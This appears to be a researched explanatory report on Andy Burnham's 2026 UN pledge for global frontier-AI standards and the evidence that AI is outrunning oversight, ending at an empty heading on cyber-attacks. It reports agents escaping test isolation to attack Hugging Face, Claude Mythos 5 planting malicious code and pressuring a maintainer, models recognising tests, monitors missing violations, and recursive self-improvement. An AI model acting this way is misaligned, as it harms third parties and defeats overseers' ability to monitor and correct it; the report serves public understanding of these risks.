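# Andy Burnham's September 2026 UN speech and the British push for global AI standards

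## The speech, the speaker and the institutions involved

On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham, who had been prime minister of the United Kingdom for nine weeks, told the United Nations General Assembly that he would put artificial intelligence at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted governments to agree on "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. He also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States.

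A few hours before Burnham made his pledge, President Donald Trump told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme for controlling AI, Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. More than 20 other countries had backed a separate call, led by Norway and Finland, which Britain did not sign. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office named Burnham's plan the Manchester Compact and set out its four aims in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), though agreement on a text was still not close.

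### Burnham and the general debate

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 without a general election, after Labour, the centre-left party in government since 2024, forced out Keir Starmer. Nobody else stood for the leadership, and Lawless reported in *Andy Burnham accuses UK of taking wrong turns since the 1980s* (2026) that 379 of the party's 403 MPs nominated him. He had been mayor of Greater Manchester since 2017 and had earlier sat in Gordon Brown's cabinet, but he was new to diplomacy at this level. He does not have to call an election until 2029, so in principle he has time to see a 2027 presidency through. But he is the seventh British prime minister since 2016, so a foreign government could reasonably wonder how long a British commitment will last.

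Burnham spoke in the general debate, which the United Nations describes as the annual meeting of heads of state and government at the start of each General Assembly session. Leaders read out prepared statements one after another, and no vote follows. *UNGA underway*, Gulf News' guide to the 2025 session, puts attendance at more than 150 leaders and the time limit at 15 minutes, which many speakers ignore. The 2026 debate ran from 22 to 26 September and resumed on the 28th. Promises made there are not binding, but they put a government on record in front of those it will later have to persuade.

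British prime ministers do not always make the trip, and in 2025 Lammy, then deputy prime minister, gave the British statement, *The United Kingdom does not stand up for one nation's rights*. Burnham had an extra reason to go. ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026) reported that he was due to meet Trump for the first time that same day, and that they were likely to discuss Ukraine, the war with Iran and British trade sanctions on Israeli settlements.

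Burnham had told reporters beforehand that he would focus on AI, but the speech covered a good deal else. *PM speech at UNGA* (2026), the transcript that Downing Street published the next morning, opens with the ten years since the Brexit referendum and the line "Britain is back", then discusses Russian disinformation at length. Burnham accused Russian agencies of forging the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC, and of attempting to meddle in Britain's 2019 election. He put the Kremlin's yearly spending on manipulating information at about £1.3 billion. In response, he ordered work to start on a National Centre for Information Defence, which would trace and disrupt such campaigns, and offered British help to other countries with upcoming elections. He mentioned AI briefly in this passage, saying it would "multiply the threat".

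He then turned to cooperation between countries and offered Britain as a go-between, starting with frontier AI. He also promised to help protect Ukraine's heat and power plants before winter and praised a bill Trump had signed the previous week to raise the cost of the war for Russia, according to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026), a summary on the site Newsroom America. On the Middle East, according to Cregor's *Burnham at UN* (2026), Burnham called the Hamas attacks of 7 October "utterly horrific", said they did not justify Israel's conduct in Gaza or the West Bank, and condemned the planned E1 settlement, which he said would drive a wedge through the West Bank.

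AI was a large part of the address but not its only subject, and news outlets emphasized different parts. Cregor's report for the *Jewish Chronicle* does not mention AI. Europa Press's *Reino Unido promete actuar por la solución de dos Estados* (2026) put the two-state solution and Ukraine's winter in its headline. Danish and Norwegian outlets led with AI standards.

### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

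Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These are currently the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The term excludes software built for a single job, such as reading mammograms, however good it is. A model that counted as frontier AI when Britain held its first AI summit in 2023 would look modest now, which makes it hard to write rules that last.

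Only a handful of firms in the United States and China develop advanced AI, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A committee of British MPs asked the first four to give evidence in October. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

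Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, began as a London start-up in 2010 and still has its headquarters there, but Google has owned it since 2014. So Burnham was proposing rules for an industry mostly under other governments' jurisdiction. Parliament can regulate what AI companies sell in Britain but has much less control over what they build in California or Hangzhou, which is the practical reason for a British prime minister to want an international agreement.

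### The G20 and the AI Security Institute

The G20 is a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It exists to discuss global economic and financial problems, as B.T. explained in *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Its presidency passes to a different member each year, with the United States holding it in 2026 and the United Kingdom in 2027. When Burnham announced the compact, a meeting in Miami was still to come under the US presidency. The presiding country sets the agenda and hosts the summit, but the group works by consensus and cannot make law. Its appeal for AI is that its members include the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

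Burnham's other instrument is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models and researches their risks. Companies show AISI their new models voluntarily, and it cannot block a release. Cavanaugh and Singer compare its work to crash-testing a car before it goes on sale, which slightly overstates AISI's power, because a carmaker has to pass its tests before it can sell in Britain.

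Within that limit, AISI has built a strong reputation. In 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to which Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos models. It has also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty governments. Cavanaugh and Singer also credit the institute with a British industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI systems for a living. That seems too generous, because the government had already counted about that many in 2024, when AISI was barely a year old.

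### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Oliver Dowden, deputy prime minister in Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, had brought the same subject to the General Assembly three years earlier to the day. On 22 September 2023, he used the general debate to announce the AI Safety Summit. According to UN News' *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*, he argued that companies and countries had entered a race to push the technology "as far and fast as possible", and that governments had to understand it and seek to govern it at great speed. He expected the danger to come from misuse, from "misadventure", and from misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people want from it. Burnham made recognisably the same case in 2026, after three more years of progress in the technology.

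The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration in which they agreed that frontier AI could do serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to work together to understand the risks. This is Burnham's best precedent for Britain getting the United States and China to sign the same document, although the declaration committed them to almost nothing. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute at the summit, building on a taskforce he had set up earlier that year. He had said shortly before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate.

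Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies made voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. The series then moved away from its original subject. France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and the closing statement dealt with "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Starmer's government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Critics suspected the real reason was that London did not want to oppose Trump, which Downing Street denied.

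Within days of the Paris summit, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on threats such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or help build weapons, and would not work on bias or free speech. A fourth summit, called the AI Impact Summit, followed in New Delhi in February 2026.

This history both helps and hurts Burnham. Britain invented the format, and at Bletchley it brought in the two countries that matter most. But his government now wants every G20 member to accept a common text, and nineteen months earlier a government of the same party rejected the Paris text, partly because it considered it too vague.

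Britain made less progress on legislation at home than on diplomacy. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, repeated the intention in softer words, but Starmer's government never introduced the bill.

### What Burnham inherited

Burnham therefore inherited a respected testing institute that had no statutory basis and relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Singer, writing three days after he took office, thought he had many of the tools he needed. They cited Britain's strength in AI models for scientific research and the public funding that some of its young AI infrastructure companies had received from the Sovereign AI Fund and the research agency ARIA.

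The weaknesses Cavanaugh and Singer list are physical. The government says some data centre projects face waits of fifteen years, with long queues for grid connections. Industrial electricity costs about three times what it does in the United States, and 80 percent of operating data centre capacity is in London. Britain will therefore be using other people's frontier models for a long while, and Cavanaugh and Singer say it is not clear on what terms. They advise building up companies that Britain can offer as bargaining chips. That may work, but the clearest case of privileged access in their article is the early look at Mythos, which they attribute to the trust AISI had earned.

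Little in Burnham's first weeks suggested that AI would become one of his causes. A briefing by the House of Lords Library (2026) for a debate on 3 September grouped the new government's announcements under ten subject headings. These included farming, housing and rough sleeping, but not AI, though the briefing is not presented as exhaustive. Burnham had also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved its functions elsewhere, with advanced AI going to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. He did promote Kanishka Narayan to minister for AI. On the day Burnham took office, Narayan warned that countries had "a narrow window" in which to shape AI or be shaped by it, a message that resembles the later UN speech.

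Burnham told the General Assembly that he would introduce new laws if the British people needed them for protection. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) later reported that the government wants an international agreement on safeguards before it introduces any dedicated AI law at home. Domestic regulation, which Labour promised in 2024 as something Britain could do by itself, must now wait for talks among G20 members with very different views on regulation.

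### Timeline, July to December 2026

- **17 July:** Burnham becomes leader of the Labour Party, unopposed.
- **20 July:** King Charles III appoints him prime minister in succession to Keir Starmer.
- **21 September:** Norway and Finland launch "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", with more than 20 countries behind it, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*.
- **22 September:** Trump rejects global control of AI at the General Assembly; Burnham makes his G20 pledge there that evening.
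- **13 October:** The date MPs set for Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence on safety testing.
- **28 October:** The date set for the Budget, which adds £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services.
- **Mid-November:** MPs publish a report on AI safety, a fortnight before Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).
- **28 November:** Burnham speaks to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
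- **29 November:** AISI writes to Burnham about the growing risks, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with no human involvement.
- **30 November:** Burnham proposes the Manchester Compact to the Liaison Committee of senior MPs and announces an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair.
- **2 December:** Business Quarter reports that international agreement will come before any dedicated British AI law.

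## What Burnham argued about AI at the United Nations

Burnham led into AI by listing Britain's diplomatic connections. He cited its ties to the United States as its closest ally, and to the EU, China, India and Brazil, along with its membership of the Security Council, the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade pact. He then called frontier AI "one of the most significant challenges and opportunities of our age", according to Hits Radio, which carried the fullest quotations.

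### From cancer diagnosis to new laws

Burnham began with the benefits of AI, saying that it is already speeding up cancer diagnosis in the UK and will be key to economic growth, education and security, as Stan reported in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026). Hits Radio also lists defence. All but the cancer claim are predictions. This positive opening fits what he had told reporters the day before, when he said he did not want to become a "doom-monger" and intended to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach, according to Stanciuc in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

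Burnham then warned that AI would disrupt the way people live and work and would be a multiplier of risk. The second claim is fairly mild, because a multiplier enlarges existing dangers. He had earlier applied the same idea to Russian disinformation. A system that escapes human control would be a new kind of danger, which Burnham raised only indirectly, through other people's warnings.

"We've all heard the warnings, which we must heed," Burnham said. It is unclear from the quote which warnings he meant. Hits Radio interpreted them as warnings from industry insiders who think AI could threaten humanity's existence, while B.T. referred more generally to safety worries that had grown in recent weeks.

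Burnham had many warnings from AI industry insiders to draw on. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, as Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all backed a slowdown, according to IBTimes UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026). Koopman's *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (2026) reported that Parliament invited Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, to give evidence after he published a stark warning.

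These warnings seem to have changed Burnham's mind. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that he and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. On the eve of the speech, Burnham told reporters that people who know about AI had made him think again. So the position he presented to the General Assembly was at most a couple of months old.

"I know how worried people are," Burnham went on. "So we have to rise to this moment." For him, that meant above all settling who makes the decisions about AI. "Fundamental decisions on this technology are too important to be left to chance," he said, and elected governments "who serve working people" had to take them. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, read this as a rebuke to technology companies. That is surely right, although Burnham gave chance as the alternative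 and did not mention companies in that sentence.

The G20 pledge followed. Burnham said the proposed principles and standards should provide "the transparency and access we need to increase our preparedness" and make AI development safe. The first purpose concerns what governments get to see, and the second concerns what companies do. A government could achieve the first without the second if it learned about a dangerous model in good time but had no means of stopping it.

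Burnham cited the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent, because governments had agreed on common principles through the G20 and then applied them at home. "That is the kind of approach we need now," he said. He also promised to draw in other countries' initiatives, "like that proposed by Norway this week". His promise of new British laws if needed fits the same sequence, with international principles first and national law afterwards, but he did not say what would make such laws necessary. The defence partnership with the United States was meant to protect critical national infrastructure.

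### Whether he said that AI could outpace regulation

Some accounts say Burnham warned the General Assembly that AI could outpace existing regulation. This looks like a reporter's paraphrase, since Hits Radio, Stan, Koopman and B.T. (via Reuters and AFP) all quote the AI passage, but none quotes him saying this. The paraphrase is fair, because his call for new global standards implies that he thinks the present ones are inadequate, but it should not be presented as a quotation.

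Burnham did say something similar ten weeks later, on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He was reading from AISI's letter, which attached the words "though remain highly uncertain" to the judgement. This is a different and more alarming claim than saying that AI could outpace regulation. Parliaments can catch up on regulation by passing laws, but a law would not help engineers control AI if they do not know how to do it.

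### The argument in five premises

Put in order, with the rhetoric removed, Burnham's case runs roughly like this:

1. The risks of frontier AI are real and growing.
2. Elected governments should take the basic decisions about it.
3. One shared set of standards is better than many different ones.
4. The G20 is a suitable place to agree on that set.
5. Britain is well suited to broker the agreement.

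Therefore Britain should use its G20 presidency to seek a single set of principles and standards.

The first two premises alone support a British law, which Parliament could pass without waiting for other countries. The third is needed to justify an international project, and Burnham seems to have said little to support it. The UN secretary-general had made the case more fully in Geneva, in remarks published by the UN. He argued that when countries agree on how to test systems and measure risk, safety "travels with the technology", whereas incompatible rules raise costs and "protect[] no one". Even if the fourth and fifth premises were both false, there would still be a case for common standards, but with another venue or broker.

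Each premise therefore needs its own test. The sections below start with the second because it concerns who should decide, which matters whatever the standards contain.

### Should elected governments decide?

Burnham treats the second premise as close to self-evident, though there are decent reasons to doubt it. He repeated it almost unchanged on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office quoted him as saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public".

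Governments know less about AI than the companies, which build the models, run the experiments and see the failures first. Even AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, and Koopman notes that Anthropic had declined to give AISI early access to its latest model. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Ministers who write rules with less information than the companies could easily forbid something harmless and miss a serious danger.

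This is a good argument for making governments better informed, but a much weaker one for leaving the decisions to the companies, because the hardest decisions are not technical. Suppose faster development would bring new medicines sooner but also raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Engineers are the right people to estimate the added risk, but they have no special authority to say whether everyone else should accept it. Governments already decide when the public may fly in an aircraft, even though its maker knows more about it than any regulator does.

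It also matters who bears the harm, and Burnham's phrase about working people, though a party slogan, contains an argument about this. If AI puts people out of work, the losses fall largely on those who own no shares in the developers and had no say in what they built. The cyberattack that took some services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions offline in November is another example, because it could harm people waiting for benefit payments even if they were not customers of any AI company. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still going on.

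Companies have their own reasons to be careful, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and ruin their reputation. But a bankrupt company cannot compensate a whole country, and a developer that slows down by itself may lose its place to a rival. US Senator Chris Murphy may have meant this when he said in September that the industry "can't" protect Americans and called on lawmakers to do it.

Burnham's other advantage over the companies is that voters can remove him. This check is slow, since he can put off an election until 2029, which is a very long time in AI. Voters can also remove only their own government. Before Burnham became prime minister, the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, one of Anthropic's models, and Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States. An elected government had made a fundamental decision about frontier AI, as Burnham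 recommends, but the foreigners it affected had no vote. Accountability to voters is therefore a good reason for the British government to decide for Britain, but a poor one for any single government to decide for the world. Burnham needs his third premise to extend the argument beyond Britain.

Elected governments also disagree, both with one another and internally. On the day of the speech, Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, Britain's main centrist party, went well beyond Burnham's proposals by calling for a treaty to pause work on super-intelligent AI and for a new international safety agency. Two weeks later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a British government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

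TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that in early September every G20 member, including Britain, backed a set of principles drafted under American leadership. These favour innovation, existing regulators, and rules aimed at demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones. Britain's endorsement is awkward for Burnham, who less than three weeks later told the General Assembly to heed the warnings about AI, the gravest of which concern harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.

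Trump does not really refute Burnham's second premise, although its opponents will cite him because Americans elected him and he chose the opposite course. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and at the UN he said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. In his own way, then, Trump agrees that an elected leader should be in charge. He rejects the third premise, that the decision should be shared with other countries. His example does show that the second premise is not enough for Burnham's argument, because a government with every right to decide may still decide to go faster.

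The word "elected" is also a problem. China's leaders do not face competitive elections and Saudi Arabia is a monarchy, yet both countries belong to the G20, and no standard for frontier AI would be of much use without China. Taken literally, the second premise excludes governments that the fourth and fifth require. Burnham would probably do better to say that governments should decide, and to use the democratic argument only to explain why British voters should want their own government to take part.

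The best practical support for the premise comes from the industry. The staff who signed the July letter were asking a government to act, and they had the technical knowledge that ministers lack. On 28 November Burnham asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what governments should be doing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that within days Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publicly called, on the same day, for strict limits. The argument that governments should defer to the companies' expertise is hard to maintain when the companies, drawing on that expertise, are asking governments to step in.

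Anthropic and OpenAI may have mixed motives. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. A large developer could also benefit from requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. These suspicions are a reason not to let the companies write the rules, so they support Burnham's premise more than they weaken it, provided that governments have enough expertise of their own to recognise proposals that mainly benefit the company making them.

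## The evidence that AI is outrunning regulation and control

Burnham's first premise was that the risks of frontier AI are real and growing. The evidence for this is much stronger now than when he spoke. On 22 September he could point to two serious incidents, a pause in training at OpenAI and many worried experts. Since then, AISI has written its letter, and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up its own development.

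### What people knew by 22 September

The larger of the two incidents happened in July, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated anyway, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the test. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German commentary on AISI's letter, the agents coordinated for five days, and OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

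The incident is worrying whether or not the agents were hostile. They did something OpenAI had not authorised, on a large scale, to a company that had no part in the test, and OpenAI's monitoring missed it. In a letter published by UK Parliament, ministers were asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient.

AISI had its own incident that month, which it disclosed on 4 August in its *Incident Report*. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Ordinary customers use these models with the filters on, so the rate of one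 run in twelve does not apply to everyday use. Still, it is awkward that Britain's own AI risk specialists lost control of a test.

Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

The warnings Burnham alluded to had already reached the House of Commons, where MPs questioned him after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Hubinger knows the systems well, but his figure is a personal judgement. The Five Eyes alliance of British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand intelligence agencies had issued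 a narrower warning in June. They expected AI to transform both cyber-attack and defence within months, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

All this showed that the risks were real, but it was weaker evidence that they were growing, because two incidents in one month are too few to establish a trend.

### What came out after the speech

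In October, AISI published a fuller account of its incident, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

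This makes it harder to judge a model by asking about its values. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test.

OpenAI was in the middle of a second pause when Burnham spoke. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access that it should not have had, and resumed on 1 October, according to its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and says it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The company itself chose to interrupt its most valuable work and change its methods, and one under more commercial pressure might have carried on.

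### How AI could come to build AI

The incidents concern control over today's models, but AISI is more worried about how quickly the next ones will arrive. Its *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, explains the mechanism.

AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, fix the computing systems that researchers depend on and carry out experiments. On some projects they also propose and test ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI calls this growing delegation "AI R&D automation".

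Delegating research to AI can create a feedback loop, because more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. While people direct the work, each round waits for someone to read the results and choose what to do next. That wait gets shorter as AI takes over more of those choices. If AI takes over all of them, the cycle can repeat without human involvement, which AISI calls recursive self-improvement.

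By that definition, recursive self-improvement has not started. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, puts the industry in its "early-to-middle stages", which makes sense only if the term includes research that people still direct.

AISI sees two dangers well before AI development is fully automated. Abilities that help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons could arrive sooner, and too quickly for anyone to measure them, assess the risk and test safeguards. Each generation of AI would also do more to shape the next, so an undetected fault in one model could pass to its successor.

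AISI adds that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider two factors that could slow it: researchers may need ever more computing power to discover better algorithms, and training a new model takes time however capable its designer is.

Diminishing returns are another brake, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson express this as a number, *r*. Suppose the total research effort that has ever gone into AI software doubles. The number of times the software's performance doubles as a result is *r*. Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research effort, so the value of *r* decides what happens next, even if the supply of chips stays fixed:

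- If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress runs away.
- If *r* is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace.
- If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the loop gradually loses force.

Full automation would remove the human bottleneck, but whether an explosion followed would depend on how hard the remaining research was.

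### AISI's letter to Burnham

AISI's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on 29 November that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times reported. They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded, in a "highly uncertain" judgement that Burnham read to MPs, that AI could outpace human control.

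ai-monitor gives the most detailed account of the figures in the letter. Several concern the difficulty of checking what AI agents do. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated system flagged some 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at about 50, or one in two thousand. A low share is not a failure in itself, since banks also use software to choose which payments a person should examine. But it means that people depend almost entirely on the software to choose correctly.

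AI models used to monitor other models can miss many violations. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, missed 19 percent of known violations when it checked another model's behaviour, and 51 percent when it was also given that model's written reasoning. This is only a guess, but the reasoning may have included justifications that led the monitor to classify violations as acceptable.

In AISI's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised in 85 percent of runs that it was being tested, even though the testers had tried to disguise this. This is a serious problem for Burnham's plans, which rely on independent verification as one of the compact's four guardrails, because inspectors learn little about how a model behaves elsewhere if it knows they are testing it.

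The letter's main evidence that AI is outrunning regulation is that companies use their most capable models internally for months, partly to build the next generation, before any government tester or member of the public gets access. ai-monitor concludes that a law that applies only once a model is released will always come too late. That seems right for recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside a company without requiring a release.

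Burnham's language was less careful than AISI's. He said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*) and told MPs "We're at the tipping point" (Constantin, 2026, *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack*). AISI's conclusion, which includes the words "could" and "highly uncertain", supports the first statement better than the second.

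### Where the companies' figures come from

AISI also relied on figures the companies produced about themselves, which are the easiest part of its case to attack. The table lists them alongside METR's estimate, the only one in the table from an outside body.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic, using ratings from its own models |
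| Research tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | OpenAI |
| AI agents' work that an average OpenAI researcher directs per working day | Half an eight-hour day (early 2026) | Almost six eight-hour days | OpenAI |
| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | About 2 (since October 2025) | METR |

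Anthropic published the 26 percent figure in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The figure counts work that Claude led under human supervision. Its weakness is that Anthropic's models rated how much of the work Anthropic's models had led. A model might overrate its own contribution, or count a long stretch of routine coding as leadership. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the rise from under 1 percent is harder to dismiss than the level, because a constant bias would affect both months.

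*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates that agents had a 46 percent success rate on tasks that researchers gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. This does not mean that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the rate would rise if they kept the difficult ones for themselves and fall if they gave agents harder tasks. The rate also varied widely by type of task, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

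The figure for agents' working days measures how much work the agents do, not how useful that work is.

### METR's estimate and the argument about it

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence because its researchers worked inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

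METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous nineteen months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and is confident that growth in computing power does not explain it.

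There are good reasons to be careful with the number. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the tests are analysed, and a figure of 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' are. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work could be slower.

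The most serious difficulty is that outsiders cannot check METR's work. METR disclosed that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A committee of MPs asked for the full report, and White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted material could help other developers go faster. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, but said Anthropic broadly agreed with its conclusions. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence by 11 December. For now, MPs are debating a central fact about frontier AI without access to the full evidence, a fairly direct sign that oversight is falling behind.

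Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is reasonable to suspect that it wanted to look fast. But reporting fast progress also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, which is not obviously good advertising. The threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and argues from METR's findings that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

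The dispute over what the doubling means is about a bottleneck in testing ideas. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding does not remove the need for these tests, which take computer time, electricity and clean data. As people and agents produce ideas faster, more ideas wait for machines to test them. He therefore regards a doubling as a practical gain that falls well short of runaway self-improvement.

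Linch replies that the same bottleneck makes the doubling more impressive. AI speeds up research work but does not directly supply more chips, so the work itself must have accelerated by much more than a factor of two. A hypothetical example shows why both points hold. Suppose researchers spend half of a project working and half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the work twelve times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times faster. Even if the work took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast unless the waiting also became shorter.

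In that example, Linch would be right about the past year and O'Shei about the next one. But the real split is unknown, and AI may also shorten the waiting by choosing better experiments. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration will compound, which a single year of data cannot establish.

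METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, although METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving quickly in public models and becoming harder to measure.

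Burnham's premise does not depend on recursive self-improvement being near, or even possible. If progress stays at METR's doubled rate, Anthropic's models will advance as much in the fourteen months between the speech and the G20 leaders' meeting in November 2027 as they would have in about 28 months at the old pace. A standard based on the models of September 2026 could be badly out of date before anyone signed it.

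### Cyber-attacks and the Department for Work and Pensions

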